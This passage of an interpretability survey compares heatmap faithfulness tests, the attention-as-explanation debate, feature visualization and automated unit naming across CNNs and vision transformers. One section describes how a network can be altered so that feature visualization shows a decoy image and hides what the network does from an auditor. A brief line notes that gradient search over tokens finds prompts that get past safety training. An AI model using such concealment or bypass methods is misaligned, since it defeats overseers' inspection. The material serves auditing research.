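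Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with something, and the choice of replacement can change which heatmap does better on the test. Suppose a toy network takes three patches with brightness 2, 1 and 1, on a scale where 0 is grey and −2 is black. It multiplies them by weights of 3, 5 and 1 and adds the results, giving a class score of 6 + 5 + 1 = 12. Input × gradient scores the patches 6, 5 and 1, so patch 1 is removed first. Gradient saliency scores them 3, 5 and 1, so patch 2 is removed first. With grey as the replacement, removing patch 1 lowers the class score by 6 and removing patch 2 lowers it by 5, which favours input × gradient. With black, the drops are 12 and 15, which favours gradient saliency.

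| Patches removed | Input × gradient, grey filling | Saliency, grey filling | Input × gradient, black filling | Saliency, black filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −15 | −15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −18 | −18 |
| Average (lower is better) | 4.75 | 5 | −5.25 | −6 |

Input × gradient scores better when the test replaces patches with grey, and saliency scores better when it replaces them with black, although both describe this network exactly. Input × gradient gives the effect of turning a patch grey, while saliency gives the effect of changing each patch by the same amount.

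Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. Input × gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion get the best possible deletion score when the tester replaces deleted parts of the image with zeros, but saliency and SmoothGrad do when the tester adds uniform noise instead. The team then ranked more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 images, and the deletion ranking changed with how the tester deleted parts of the image. The ranking was just as unstable on a ViT.

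Insertion gave steadier rankings, but the steadiness came from a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still unlike anything in the training data, so the test mostly rewarded maps that quickly made the image look normal again. None of the usual fillings removed information without making the image unnatural. The ResNet confidently predicted a class even for images made entirely of filling.

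A falling score can therefore mean either that the network lost important information or that the image was unlike those it was trained on. ROAR (Hooker et al., 2019) addresses this by retraining the network on the damaged images. But this requires a separate network for each heatmap method, and the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class, for example when the hole is shaped like a bird.

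In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided each image into 16 patches and fine-tuned the network on a training set in which half the images had one random patch blanked out. They then blanked one patch at a time in the test images and measured how much the class score dropped. They calculated the rank correlation between these drops and the heatmap's total for each patch. A correlation of 1 means that the heatmap ranked the patches in the same order as the drops did, and 0 means no relation.

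Blanking the most damaging patch of each image cut the original ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 42%. The fine-tuned network still reached 54% on such images, so some of the original loss probably occurred because the images were unfamiliar. A ViT-B/16 fell from 81% to 58% and reached 65% after fine-tuning, so blank patches seem to disturb it less than they disturb the ResNet.

| Method on a ResNet-50 | Correlation before fine-tuning | Correlation after fine-tuning |
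|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, uniform baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Input × gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM's lead disappeared once the network had been trained on images with blank patches. The ranking was nearly the same whether removed patches were filled with zeros, noise or blur, with correlations of at least 0.96. The test removes one patch at a time, so it can't detect patches that matter only in combination. With only 16 patches, it is also coarse, but when 64 were used, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

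### Comparing with a known answer

For a real photograph, nobody knows which pixels the network relied on. Object outlines are not a reliable substitute, because a network might recognize dogs by their leashes, and a faithful heatmap should then highlight the leash.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided this problem by using computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They can render the same bird without its beak, measure how far the class score drops, and compare that drop with the importance the heatmap gives the beak. The training set included birds with missing parts, so such images were familiar to the networks. The approach still assumes that each part contributes separately, and cartoon birds are much simpler than photographs.

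In tests of 24 combinations of network and explanation method, most methods could identify the important parts, but all were poor at ranking them by importance.

These problems are older than vision transformers. Guided backpropagation failed on an Inception network two years before the ViT preprint, and the best general-purpose method in the 2024 test scored only 0.255 on a ResNet-50. In the same test, heatmaps became less faithful as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers. The switch to transformers is therefore responsible for a weak heatmap on a ViT only if the same method did better on a comparable CNN.

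### Whether attention counts as an explanation

Transformers have some problems of their own, starting with attention weights, which people often display as if they were importance scores. The dispute over this practice began with language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention on a variety of language tasks and found that the learned weights often had little correlation with gradient-based importance. They also found that very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions. This can happen when two tokens carry nearly the same values, because moving attention from one to the other then changes almost nothing.

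Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just the attention weights. They worked with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and proposed four checks:

- Replace the learned weights with uniform ones. If the model does just as well, the task can't show whether attention is informative.
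- Train the model with several random seeds to see how much attention varies anyway.
- Freeze weights from a trained model and use them in a separate diagnostic.
- Train a whole model to reach the same predictions with different attention, instead of altering the weights after training.

Such alternative weights did exist, but they performed poorly on the diagnostic with frozen weights. This suggests that the original weights contained useful information about the task that the alternatives lacked.

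Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. The alternatives that Jain and Wallace found rule out attention only if an explanation has to be the only one compatible with a prediction, rather than one reasonable account among several. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the disagreement would not be resolved soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees with measured importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that it is unsuitable for building trust. Trust is a separate question from faithfulness, since people can trust a map that is wrong.

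For a ViT heatmap, the claim to test is only that the highlighted patches influenced the output. Attention alone is weak evidence for this. In a 2024 test by Hesse and colleagues, attention rollout ranked only in the middle on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues found that the highest point of its maps fell inside the object's bounding box on 64% of images, barely more often than chance. The maps are stable, but this is little evidence that they are faithful, because they are nearly flat and a completely flat map would be perfectly stable.

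### Bright spots in the background

Attention maps from many ViTs also have bright spots over empty sky or blank walls. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced these spots to patch tokens with an unusually large norm (vector length). The ViT stores information about the whole image in these tokens, which tend to come from background patches that contain little information of their own. The bright spots correctly show where attention went, but they are misleading because the tokens no longer describe the patches they came from.

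Register tokens give the network a separate place for this information. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of ViT with them: DeiT-III, which learns from labels; OpenCLIP, which learns from captions; and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The large norms disappeared from the patch tokens in all three.

This remedy requires retraining the network, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes one that works on existing models. A small number of MLP units produce the large norms, and moving their activations to an extra, untrained token when the model runs cleans up the maps about as well. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed several of the original findings but found that some did not hold for every model they tested.

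Registers make attention maps much easier to read and are worth having for any method that uses attention. They don't settle the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions, because even a clean attention map shows only where the model attended.

### CNNs and ViTs compared

Ordinary deletion scores can't show whether heatmaps are as faithful on ViTs as on CNNs, because the scores depend partly on how confident a network's outputs are. A ViT and a ResNet can therefore get different scores for equally faithful heatmaps. Hesse and colleagues' single-patch test avoids this problem by comparing only rankings.

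In that test, most methods did best on VGG-16, an older CNN, worse on ResNet-50 and worst on ViT-B/16. The best methods on the ViT were Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method and integrated gradients with a uniform baseline. The ViT was also the most accurate network (83%, compared with 77% for the ResNet and 72% for VGG-16), and across all the networks in the study, faithfulness tended to fall as accuracy rose. Because the comparison included only one ViT, it can't show how much of the gap comes from attention and how much from the general trend toward more complicated networks.

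The results for transformers were better on the synthetic birds in *FunnyBirds*. The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues, applied to ViT-B/16, had the second-highest overall score, ahead of every general-purpose method on a standard CNN. Only BagNet, a CNN built to be explainable by classifying small pieces of the image separately, scored higher. The older methods, Input × gradient and Grad-CAM, worked better on the CNNs than on the ViT.

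Nishankar and colleagues covered more kinds of transformer, but their main faithfulness measure was almost pure noise. It correlates heatmap values with changes in the network's output when groups of pixels are altered. The averages on all eight networks fell between −0.072 and 0.085, scores for single images varied far more than the averages did, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Their measurements of where the heatmaps fall are more informative. All six methods scored against exact object outlines put less of their heatmap inside the object on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, with gaps from 2 percentage points for Grad-CAM to 18 for VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad.

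They also found that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, clearly failed only with attention across the whole image. Its heatmap peaked inside the object's box on 97% of images with the ResNet but on 49% with the ViT, which is worse than chance. The method divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every token influences the class score through the same softmax. Grad-CAM++ was as stable as plain Grad-CAM on Swin-B, which uses windowed attention.

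Plain Grad-CAM was unstable on the ViT in the team's main results, probably because of the software. When the team reran the test on 100 images with different code, Grad-CAM's average sensitivity to small image changes was 0.27 on the ViT and 0.32 on the ResNet.

Heatmaps for ViTs are therefore still less faithful than those for CNNs on natural images, although the best transformer-specific method has arguably caught up on synthetic ones. Neither of the tests by Hesse and colleagues included AttnLRP or LibraGrad, so the newest repairs might have closed some of the gap. The earlier verdict that Grad-CAM "carried over after repair" now looks unproven, because it requires maps as faithful as those on a CNN. The verdict that integrated gradients "survived only as an idea" is probably too harsh. It was based on where the method's highest pixel falls, but one version of the method tied for the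 best score on a ViT in the most careful test available.

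## Generating the image that most excites a unit

Heatmaps show which parts of a photograph influenced a network's output, but not what each unit inside the network responds to. Feature visualization is meant to show this by generating a new image. A program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit activates as strongly as possible. The resulting image should show what the unit detects, such as fur or a car wheel.

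### The procedure on a convolutional network

Erhan and colleagues described the basic idea in 2009. Later work builds on the version in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which came with a software library called Lucid and includes a picture for every channel of InceptionV1.

Let a(x) be a channel's activation on image x, averaged over all positions. Each step moves the image a little way along the gradient, with step size η:

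x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Gradient saliency displays this kind of gradient once, whereas this method uses it to adjust the image over thousands of steps while keeping the network's weights fixed. To generate an image of a whole class, the team maximized the class score rather than the probability, because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes.

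Unconstrained optimization produces an image full of fine static that the unit responds to strongly but that never occurs in photographs. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Pooling and convolutions that skip positions seem to contribute to the static by leaving a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

One remedy is to shift the image at random before each step. Olah and colleagues moved it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. This removes patterns that excite the unit only in one exact position. For example, a toy unit might multiply a row of eight pixels by its weights and add up the results. If the weights alternate between 1 and −1, matching stripes score 8, but they score −8 after a shift of one pixel (with the last pixel wrapping round to the front),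 so the average is 0. If the weights are four 1s followed by four −1s, the matching image scores 8 and still scores 4 after the shift, for an average of 6. A real unit responds to a mixture of fine and broad patterns, and under random shifts the broad ones raise its average response more.

A penalty can also discourage static directly. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the program subtracts a multiple of it from the activation. But the penalty also weakens real edges, because they are large differences between neighbouring pixels.

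The frequency-based parameterization avoids some of this damage. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to stripes one pixel wide, and photographs have most of their energy in the broad ones. The 2017 method adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, and scales them so that broad shapes develop quickly and fine patterns slowly. It also removes the usual correlations between colours. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently points towards it. The change of variables doesn't alter which images score highest, but it does affect which of them the search reaches. The team could not tell whether it did more than speed up the search.

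Searching a dataset for photographs that excite a unit is simpler than generating an image, but Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates what causes the unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. A single generated image can still mislead. The image for one InceptionV1 unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the team optimized several images to excite the unit and differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Photographs that excited the unit, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture, confirmed this. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which no single image would have revealed.

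### Which layer of a vision transformer to use

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied the same procedure to ViTs. They first tried it on the keys, queries and values of the attention layers, but got high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. The images became readable when they instead maximized single units in the MLP layer, after the GELU.

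The transformer method maximises the sum of one unit's activation over all patches. It keeps the total variation penalty and random shifts, now of up to 32 pixels, and adds random colour changes and noise that fades out during the run. One picture takes 400 steps and at most 90 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

The team attributes the failure to keys, queries and values having only a quarter as many numbers per token as the MLP layer, so each number has to represent more concepts. Another explanation is that keys, queries and values lack a privileged basis. A single coordinate of a query would then be an arbitrary direction, and maximizing it would pull the image towards several features at once.

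Both explanations have some evidence. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than single channels, which suggests that the basis matters even when the width stays the same. Ghiasi and colleagues visualized the inputs of attention layers and got roughly meaningful pictures in the early layers but not in the deep ones. Crowding explains that difference better, because these inputs lack a privileged basis at every depth. Generating pictures for random directions in the MLP layer would help to separate the two explanations, because those directions lie in the same wide layer but outside its privileged basis.

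The repair worked on 38 models, including DeiT, CoaT, ConViT, PiT, Swin and Twins as well as plain ViTs. Images for early layers showed edges and textures, and images for later layers showed objects, as in a CNN. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which labels units instead of generating images for them, found the same progression in ViTs.

To check a generated image, Ghiasi and colleagues placed it beside the ImageNet photographs that most excited the unit, and mapped where in each photograph the unit fired. One generated image looked like gravel, and in the top photograph, which showed a lizard on a gravel road, the unit fired on the gravel and not on the lizard. In the last layer, these maps became nearly uniform. When the team gave the classifier trained on the class token a single patch token instead, it was still right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% normally, so by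 the last layer every patch token contains a good deal of information about the whole image. This is compatible with Raghu and colleagues' finding that these tokens also resemble their own patches.

The pictures from ViTs had better backgrounds than those from CNNs, so the team tested how the networks use backgrounds. When they masked out the object, a ViT-B/16 still included the right class in its top five predictions for 31.6% of images, compared with 18.7% for a ResNet-50. When they masked out the background instead, the figures were 95.6% and 89.7%. The masks were rectangular, so some background always remained around the object. ViTs also lost less accuracy than ResNets when the team filtered out fine texture.

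Units looked different in models trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions. One unit's generated picture contained skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that excited it most showed bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, so the unit seems to respond to death as a theme. Another responded to disco balls, loudspeakers and record players. The generated picture can mislead without the photographs. A third unit's picture showed a crowd of people, but its top photographs showed many copies of all sorts of objects, so the unit seems to respond more to repetition than to people.

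### Keeping the images natural

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the 2017 method fails on large modern ResNets as well as ViTs, however many random transformations one adds. They averaged the frequencies of 10 pictures generated from a ViT for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and found far more energy at high frequencies than photographs have. They did not see this in older CNNs such as VGG. A search can exploit a weak response that photographs rarely trigger, so fine patterns can easily excite ViTs even though ViTs rely on them less for recognizing photographs.

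Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave. Each wave has a magnitude r, which says how strong it is, and a phase φ, which says where its peaks lie. People recognize objects mainly from phase. MACO sets r to its average over natural images and optimizes only φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. The fine waves have a fixed, small magnitude, so static can't dominate the picture. The method needs only two random alterations, cropping and added noise, and no penalty.

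Fel and colleagues tested MACO's class pictures on six other classifiers. For pictures made from a ViT, the classifiers named the intended class in 48% to 84% of cases, compared with 25% to 62% for the 2017 method. For a ResNet, the ranges were 82% to 97% with MACO and 20% to 64% with the 2017 method. MACO therefore helped on both architectures, but more on the ResNet.

Constraining the images to look natural can make them excite the unit less. On FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts different patch sizes, leaving out the crops and noise raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the pictures less natural. MACO searches only among images that resemble photographs in their frequencies, so it may miss the image that most excites a unit. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that exposing an unwanted feature may require an image outside that range.

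*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) moved further away from maximization by matching the activations of reference images. These are either random photographs of a class or the image patches that most excite an inner unit. The method records how strongly each channel fires across positions in the reference images, then adjusts the new image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages patterns that repeat across the image, because they would produce too many high activations. For inner units, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reduces the weight of activations that don't affect the unit, such as those from grass behind an animal.

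The team asked a CLIP model to name the class of each generated picture. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Network | 2017 method | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

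The older methods do about as badly on ConvNeXt, which has no attention, as on the ViTs, so attention can't be the main reason for the unreadable pictures. The newer design choices that ConvNeXt shares with transformers are more likely causes. MACO scores much lower in Görgün and colleagues' tests than in its own paper, perhaps because they used smaller pictures and a different judge.

VITAL's scores also need some caution, because the method receives photographs of the right class and copies their statistics. Its images can therefore be expected to look like that class, and on ViT-L/16 they are easier to recognize than real photographs. Because it copies these statistics, VITAL is a good way to summarize what a set of images has in common inside a network, but a weaker test of what the network itself responds to. The paper also leaves relevance rules designed for transformers to future work.

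Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, kept the original objective of maximizing a unit's activation and built one framework for the inner layers of both CNNs and ViTs. They also used it to generate adversarial examples, which other work on activation maximization usually tries to avoid.

### Comparing generated images with photographs

A readable picture is useful only if it helps someone predict what the unit will do. In October 2020, the month of the ViT preprint, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly excited a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. The example images came from the 2017 method in one condition and were ImageNet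 photographs in another.

In the first experiment, 10 people answered correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% with generated images and 91% with photographs. With only one example image, the scores were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople, and people did not score significantly higher on channels that Olah and colleagues had picked for their clarity than on random ones.

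One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to predict responses to natural images. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether generated images better reveal how a network reacts to unusual inputs. The test images also came from the extremes of each channel's range, which made the task easier for all participants.

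Fel and colleagues tried a harder task with 174 people and included a ViT. Each question showed two copies of one photograph with different parts hidden, and participants chose the copy that would excite a class unit more. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with no example images, and twice as high with a version of MACO that made unimportant areas transparent. Images from the 2017 method gave no significant improvement.

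The ViT was the hardest network to predict, and the odds of a correct prediction were about 1.6 times as high for the ResNet-50. That gap is an average that includes people who saw no pictures, and the statistical model uses a single gap for all groups, so the result doesn't show that the pictures work worse on ViTs. The study covered only class units, so it gives no evidence about the MLP units that Ghiasi and colleagues visualized.

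In a study with 58 people, Görgün and colleagues found that participants preferred VITAL to MACO and described its pictures more accurately. For inner units, however, participants rated how well each picture matched the image patches that most activated the unit, and VITAL uses such patches as its references. None of the study's three tasks required people to predict a unit's response.

### Networks built to mislead

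Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone can change what feature visualization displays with almost no effect on how the network handles photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to donuts. A separate classifier E gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image, and k is a very large number. The new unit computes

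A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, the second term is zero and A equals D, so following the gradient produces an image of a donut. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time because an image that begins as noise is easy to recognize. Adding such circuits to every unit of the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The team could also make the units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

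A second method needs no classifier. Generated images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so the team added filters to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until a unit's activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. The images generated for all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

An auditor should take this seriously, because a developer could hide something from an inspection that relies on generated images. For ordinary networks, a test on an unaltered InceptionV1 is more important. Geirhos and colleagues compared each layer's activations for photographs of a class with its activations for the generated image of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity stayed close to 0 through the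 first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A generated image for a cat class can therefore produce the right output even though its activations in most layers are unlike those for photographs of cats.

They also proved that knowing the images that most and least excite a unit isn't enough to guarantee good predictions of its response to other images, because many functions share the same peak and differ everywhere else. The proof holds for neural networks in general and even for convex functions. But this is a worst-case result, and people in the study by Borowski and colleagues predicted the responses of InceptionV1's channels well above chance.

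Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and always together with other evidence. Olah and colleagues had already written that it would never be enough by itself. Nanfack and colleagues (2024) showed that someone can also manipulate which photographs excite a unit most, so photographs aren't completely reliable either.

All these reliability tests used CNNs. VITAL should do better on the activation comparison because it is designed to match activations in several layers, but a good score would therefore be weaker evidence of reliability.

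### Language models

A language model replaces each token with a vector from a table, and software can compute the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to that vector. But a step along the gradient almost always ends at a vector that doesn't match any token. Suppose the vectors were single numbers, with "cat" at 1 and "dog" at 3, and a unit responded most strongly at 2. Following the gradient would lead to 2, and rounding to either word might lose most of the activation.

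One can instead search over whole tokens. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each replacement would help:

change in activation ≈ (new vector − old vector) · gradient

The program runs the model on the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Researchers use this kind of search to find prompts that get past a language model's safety training. A similar search can find text that strongly excites a unit, but the result is often gibberish, much like the static in images. Shifting an image by a few pixels can filter out static, but text has no close equivalent. Rewarding fluent text helps, but it requires a model of fluent text, and then it is hard to tell which parts of the result reflect the unit and which reflect that model.

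Researchers can avoid these problems by searching a dataset. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the passages where each unit fires most. One pass covers every unit, and the examples are readable because people wrote them. A textbook chapter, also titled *Feature Visualization*, describes units found this way that fire at the ends of lines or inside web addresses. The search can't find a trigger that is missing from the dataset, and researchers can mistake something that usually appears beside a trigger for the trigger itself. Given how well photographs did against generated images on InceptionV1, language researchers probably lost less than one might expect by searching for examples instead of generating them.

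### Verdict

On ViTs, feature visualization *carried over after repair*. The core procedure is intact, and it produces readable pictures when applied to MLP units with better control of fine frequencies. Its faithfulness remains unproven, because no study here tests whether pictures of inner ViT units predict behaviour as well as pictures of CNN channels do. VITAL only partly fits this verdict because it replaces maximization with a different goal.

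Researchers who study language models still want to know what excites a unit most, but they usually look for it in existing text rather than generating it through feature visualization.

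## Naming what a unit responds to

Someone has to look at the generated image or set of photographs for a unit and decide what the unit detects, such as fur. InceptionV1 has roughly seven thousand units, and ViT-Base has about five times as many in its MLP layers alone, so researchers have tried to automate the naming.

### Network dissection on a convolutional network

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit as if its job were to outline one kind of thing, and checked what it outlined best. They merged several labelled image collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark exact pixels. The procedure has five steps:

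1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These form the unit's mask.
4. For every concept, divide the number of pixels in both the unit's mask and the concept's mask by the number in either, counted over the whole dataset. This is the intersection over union.
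5. If the best score is above 0.04, name the unit after that concept.

Suppose a unit's mask has 400 pixels, the mask for "dog" has 500, and they share 180. Together they cover 400 + 500 − 180 = 720 pixels, so the score is 180/720 = 0.25. This is a strong match. In the longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the best bus and aeroplane detectors scored above about 0.25. The cutoff is much lower. For masks of the same sizes, 35 shared pixels would be enough, so more than 90% of the unit's mask could lie outside the dog. Changing the cutoff changes how many units get a name, but Bau and colleagues found that it doesn't change the ranking of networks.

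Because the cutoff is so lenient, the team's check with human raters is a better guide to how many units had a usable name. Raters looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. For the units that people could interpret, the raters judged whether a label described most of the patches.

| AlexNet layer | Units people could interpret | Human-written labels accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
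|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, raters accepted the labels for 71% of 194 units, which is about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. In the first layer, only about 22% of units got a label that raters accepted. Raters also accepted 75% of the last layer's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels. Some errors are near misses, such as the label "chequered" for a unit that people called a window detector. Giving each unit a single name can also hide a second meaning. Zhou and colleagues show an InceptionV1 unit that fires on both white ellipses and jets.

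### Rotating the channels

Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels are easier to interpret than mixtures of channels. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single units, which would make naming individual channels rather arbitrary.

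The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can undo it. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, accuracy reached 51.7% with rotated channels, compared with 51.9% without rotation. Training had therefore given the individual channels meanings that the network didn't need for classifying scenes. This is good evidence that CNN channels have a privileged basis in practice as well as in theory. Batch normalization also substantially reduced the number of concepts. The team's intuition is that it lets the channels rotate more easily during training.

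### What changes on a vision transformer

The calculation doesn't depend on convolution, so software can enlarge and threshold an MLP unit's grid of patch activations in the same way as a CNN map. The grid is coarse compared with a pixel mask, but the final maps of ResNets are coarser still, and Bau and colleagues got their highest counts of distinct concepts from those maps.

Mixing between tokens is a more serious problem. If a unit responds to dogs, but attention has spread the information about a dog to every patch, the unit fires over all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. If the dog covers 500 of them, the score is 500/50,176, or about 0.01, which is too low for the unit to be named "dog". It may be named after a scene instead, because Broden's scene labels cover whole images. The nearly uniform maps that Ghiasi and colleagues found in the last layer of a ViT suggest this happens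 in practice.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method that splits activations into concepts tied to words. On the patch tokens of a ViT-B/16, the concepts reconstructed the activations well, but their maps were poorly localized, and deleting concepts had almost no effect on the prediction. The paper attributes this to the prediction passing through the class token, which a test that alters patch tokens can miss.

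Users also have to choose which activations to label. As with feature visualization, MLP units are the safer choice, because labels for residual stream coordinates could be as poor as labels for AlexNet's rotated channels.

### Labels without pixel masks

*CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating written descriptions of units, points out that network dissection needs images with pixel-level labels. Network dissection also can't correctly name a unit that responds to something outside its list of concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) removed the need for pixel-level labels by using CLIP.

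As *From Colors to Classes* describes it, the procedure starts with a list of words and a collection of unlabelled photographs. CLIP scores how well each word fits each photograph. The program records the unit's activation on each photograph, then picks the word whose scores best match those activations. For example, a unit might have activations of 9, 8 and 1 on three photographs. If CLIP's scores are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.15 for "dog" and 0.15, 0.28 and 0.30 for "grass", the program names the unit "dog".

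This works on a ViT without modification because it needs only one number per image for each unit. However, it ignores where in the image the unit fires, so it has trouble distinguishing a dog detector from a leash detector if dogs and leashes usually appear together. Mistakes in CLIP's scores also lead to mistakes in the labels. In a ViT-B/16 trained on object categories, the most interpretable units responded to places such as kitchens and highways. These units may summarize the whole image, but the method could also favour such labels because it compares whole images.

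The program always finds a best word, even for a unit that makes no sense. *From Colors to Classes* therefore adds a minimum similarity, which adapts to the data and averaged 0.17 across the layers of its ViT. An average of 317 units passed. That number depends on the cutoff, so it can't be compared directly with the share of AlexNet units that people could interpret.

### Descriptions in free text

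Other systems dropped the fixed list of words. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from descriptions that people wrote for units and generates a phrase for a new one. MAIA, from 2024, equips a vision-language model with tools for running experiments. The model can find photographs that activate a unit, edit them, and revise its description according to how the unit responds.

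In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to describe the units of another. To score a description, they had a model use it to predict the unit's activation on each token of a text, then compared the predictions with the real activations. Huang and colleagues later questioned whether such explanations are correct, as Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel note in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. A description can fit all of a unit's strongest examples and still be wrong. For instance, "years" is too broad a description for a unit that fires on 1994 and 1997 but not on any year outside the 1990s.

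Researchers studying ViTs now often label features from small sparse networks trained on the activations, partly because blind raters in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found such features easier to interpret than raw units at every layer. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) labelled features of this kind to study how ViTs recognize abstract ideas such as anger. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, listed concrete things that appeared in the icons, such as fire or a face, and then marked which of them each icon contained. The team named each feature by the rank correlation between its activations and these marks. The method closely resembles network dissection, except that a language model replaces the human annotators and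 labels whole images instead of pixels.

People who checked lists of ten concrete words for an icon found an average of 0.68 words that didn't apply, compared with 8.36 for random lists. That supports the annotations but doesn't test the names of the features. Ding and colleagues also hide any name that doesn't apply to the icon, so a feature that responds to both red things and circles is labeled only "red" when the icon has no circle. This is sensible for features with several meanings, but it makes wrong names harder to notice because every name shown matches something in the picture.

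### Comparing units across nine networks

A program can name a unit even if the unit makes no sense to people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people understand units in nine networks. It used Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people choose between two photographs, and gave them nine strongly and nine weakly exciting images as examples.

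The networks were InceptionV1, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, plus a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples and versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images. They ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. The team collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed its quality checks. It tested only the MLP layers of the ViTs.

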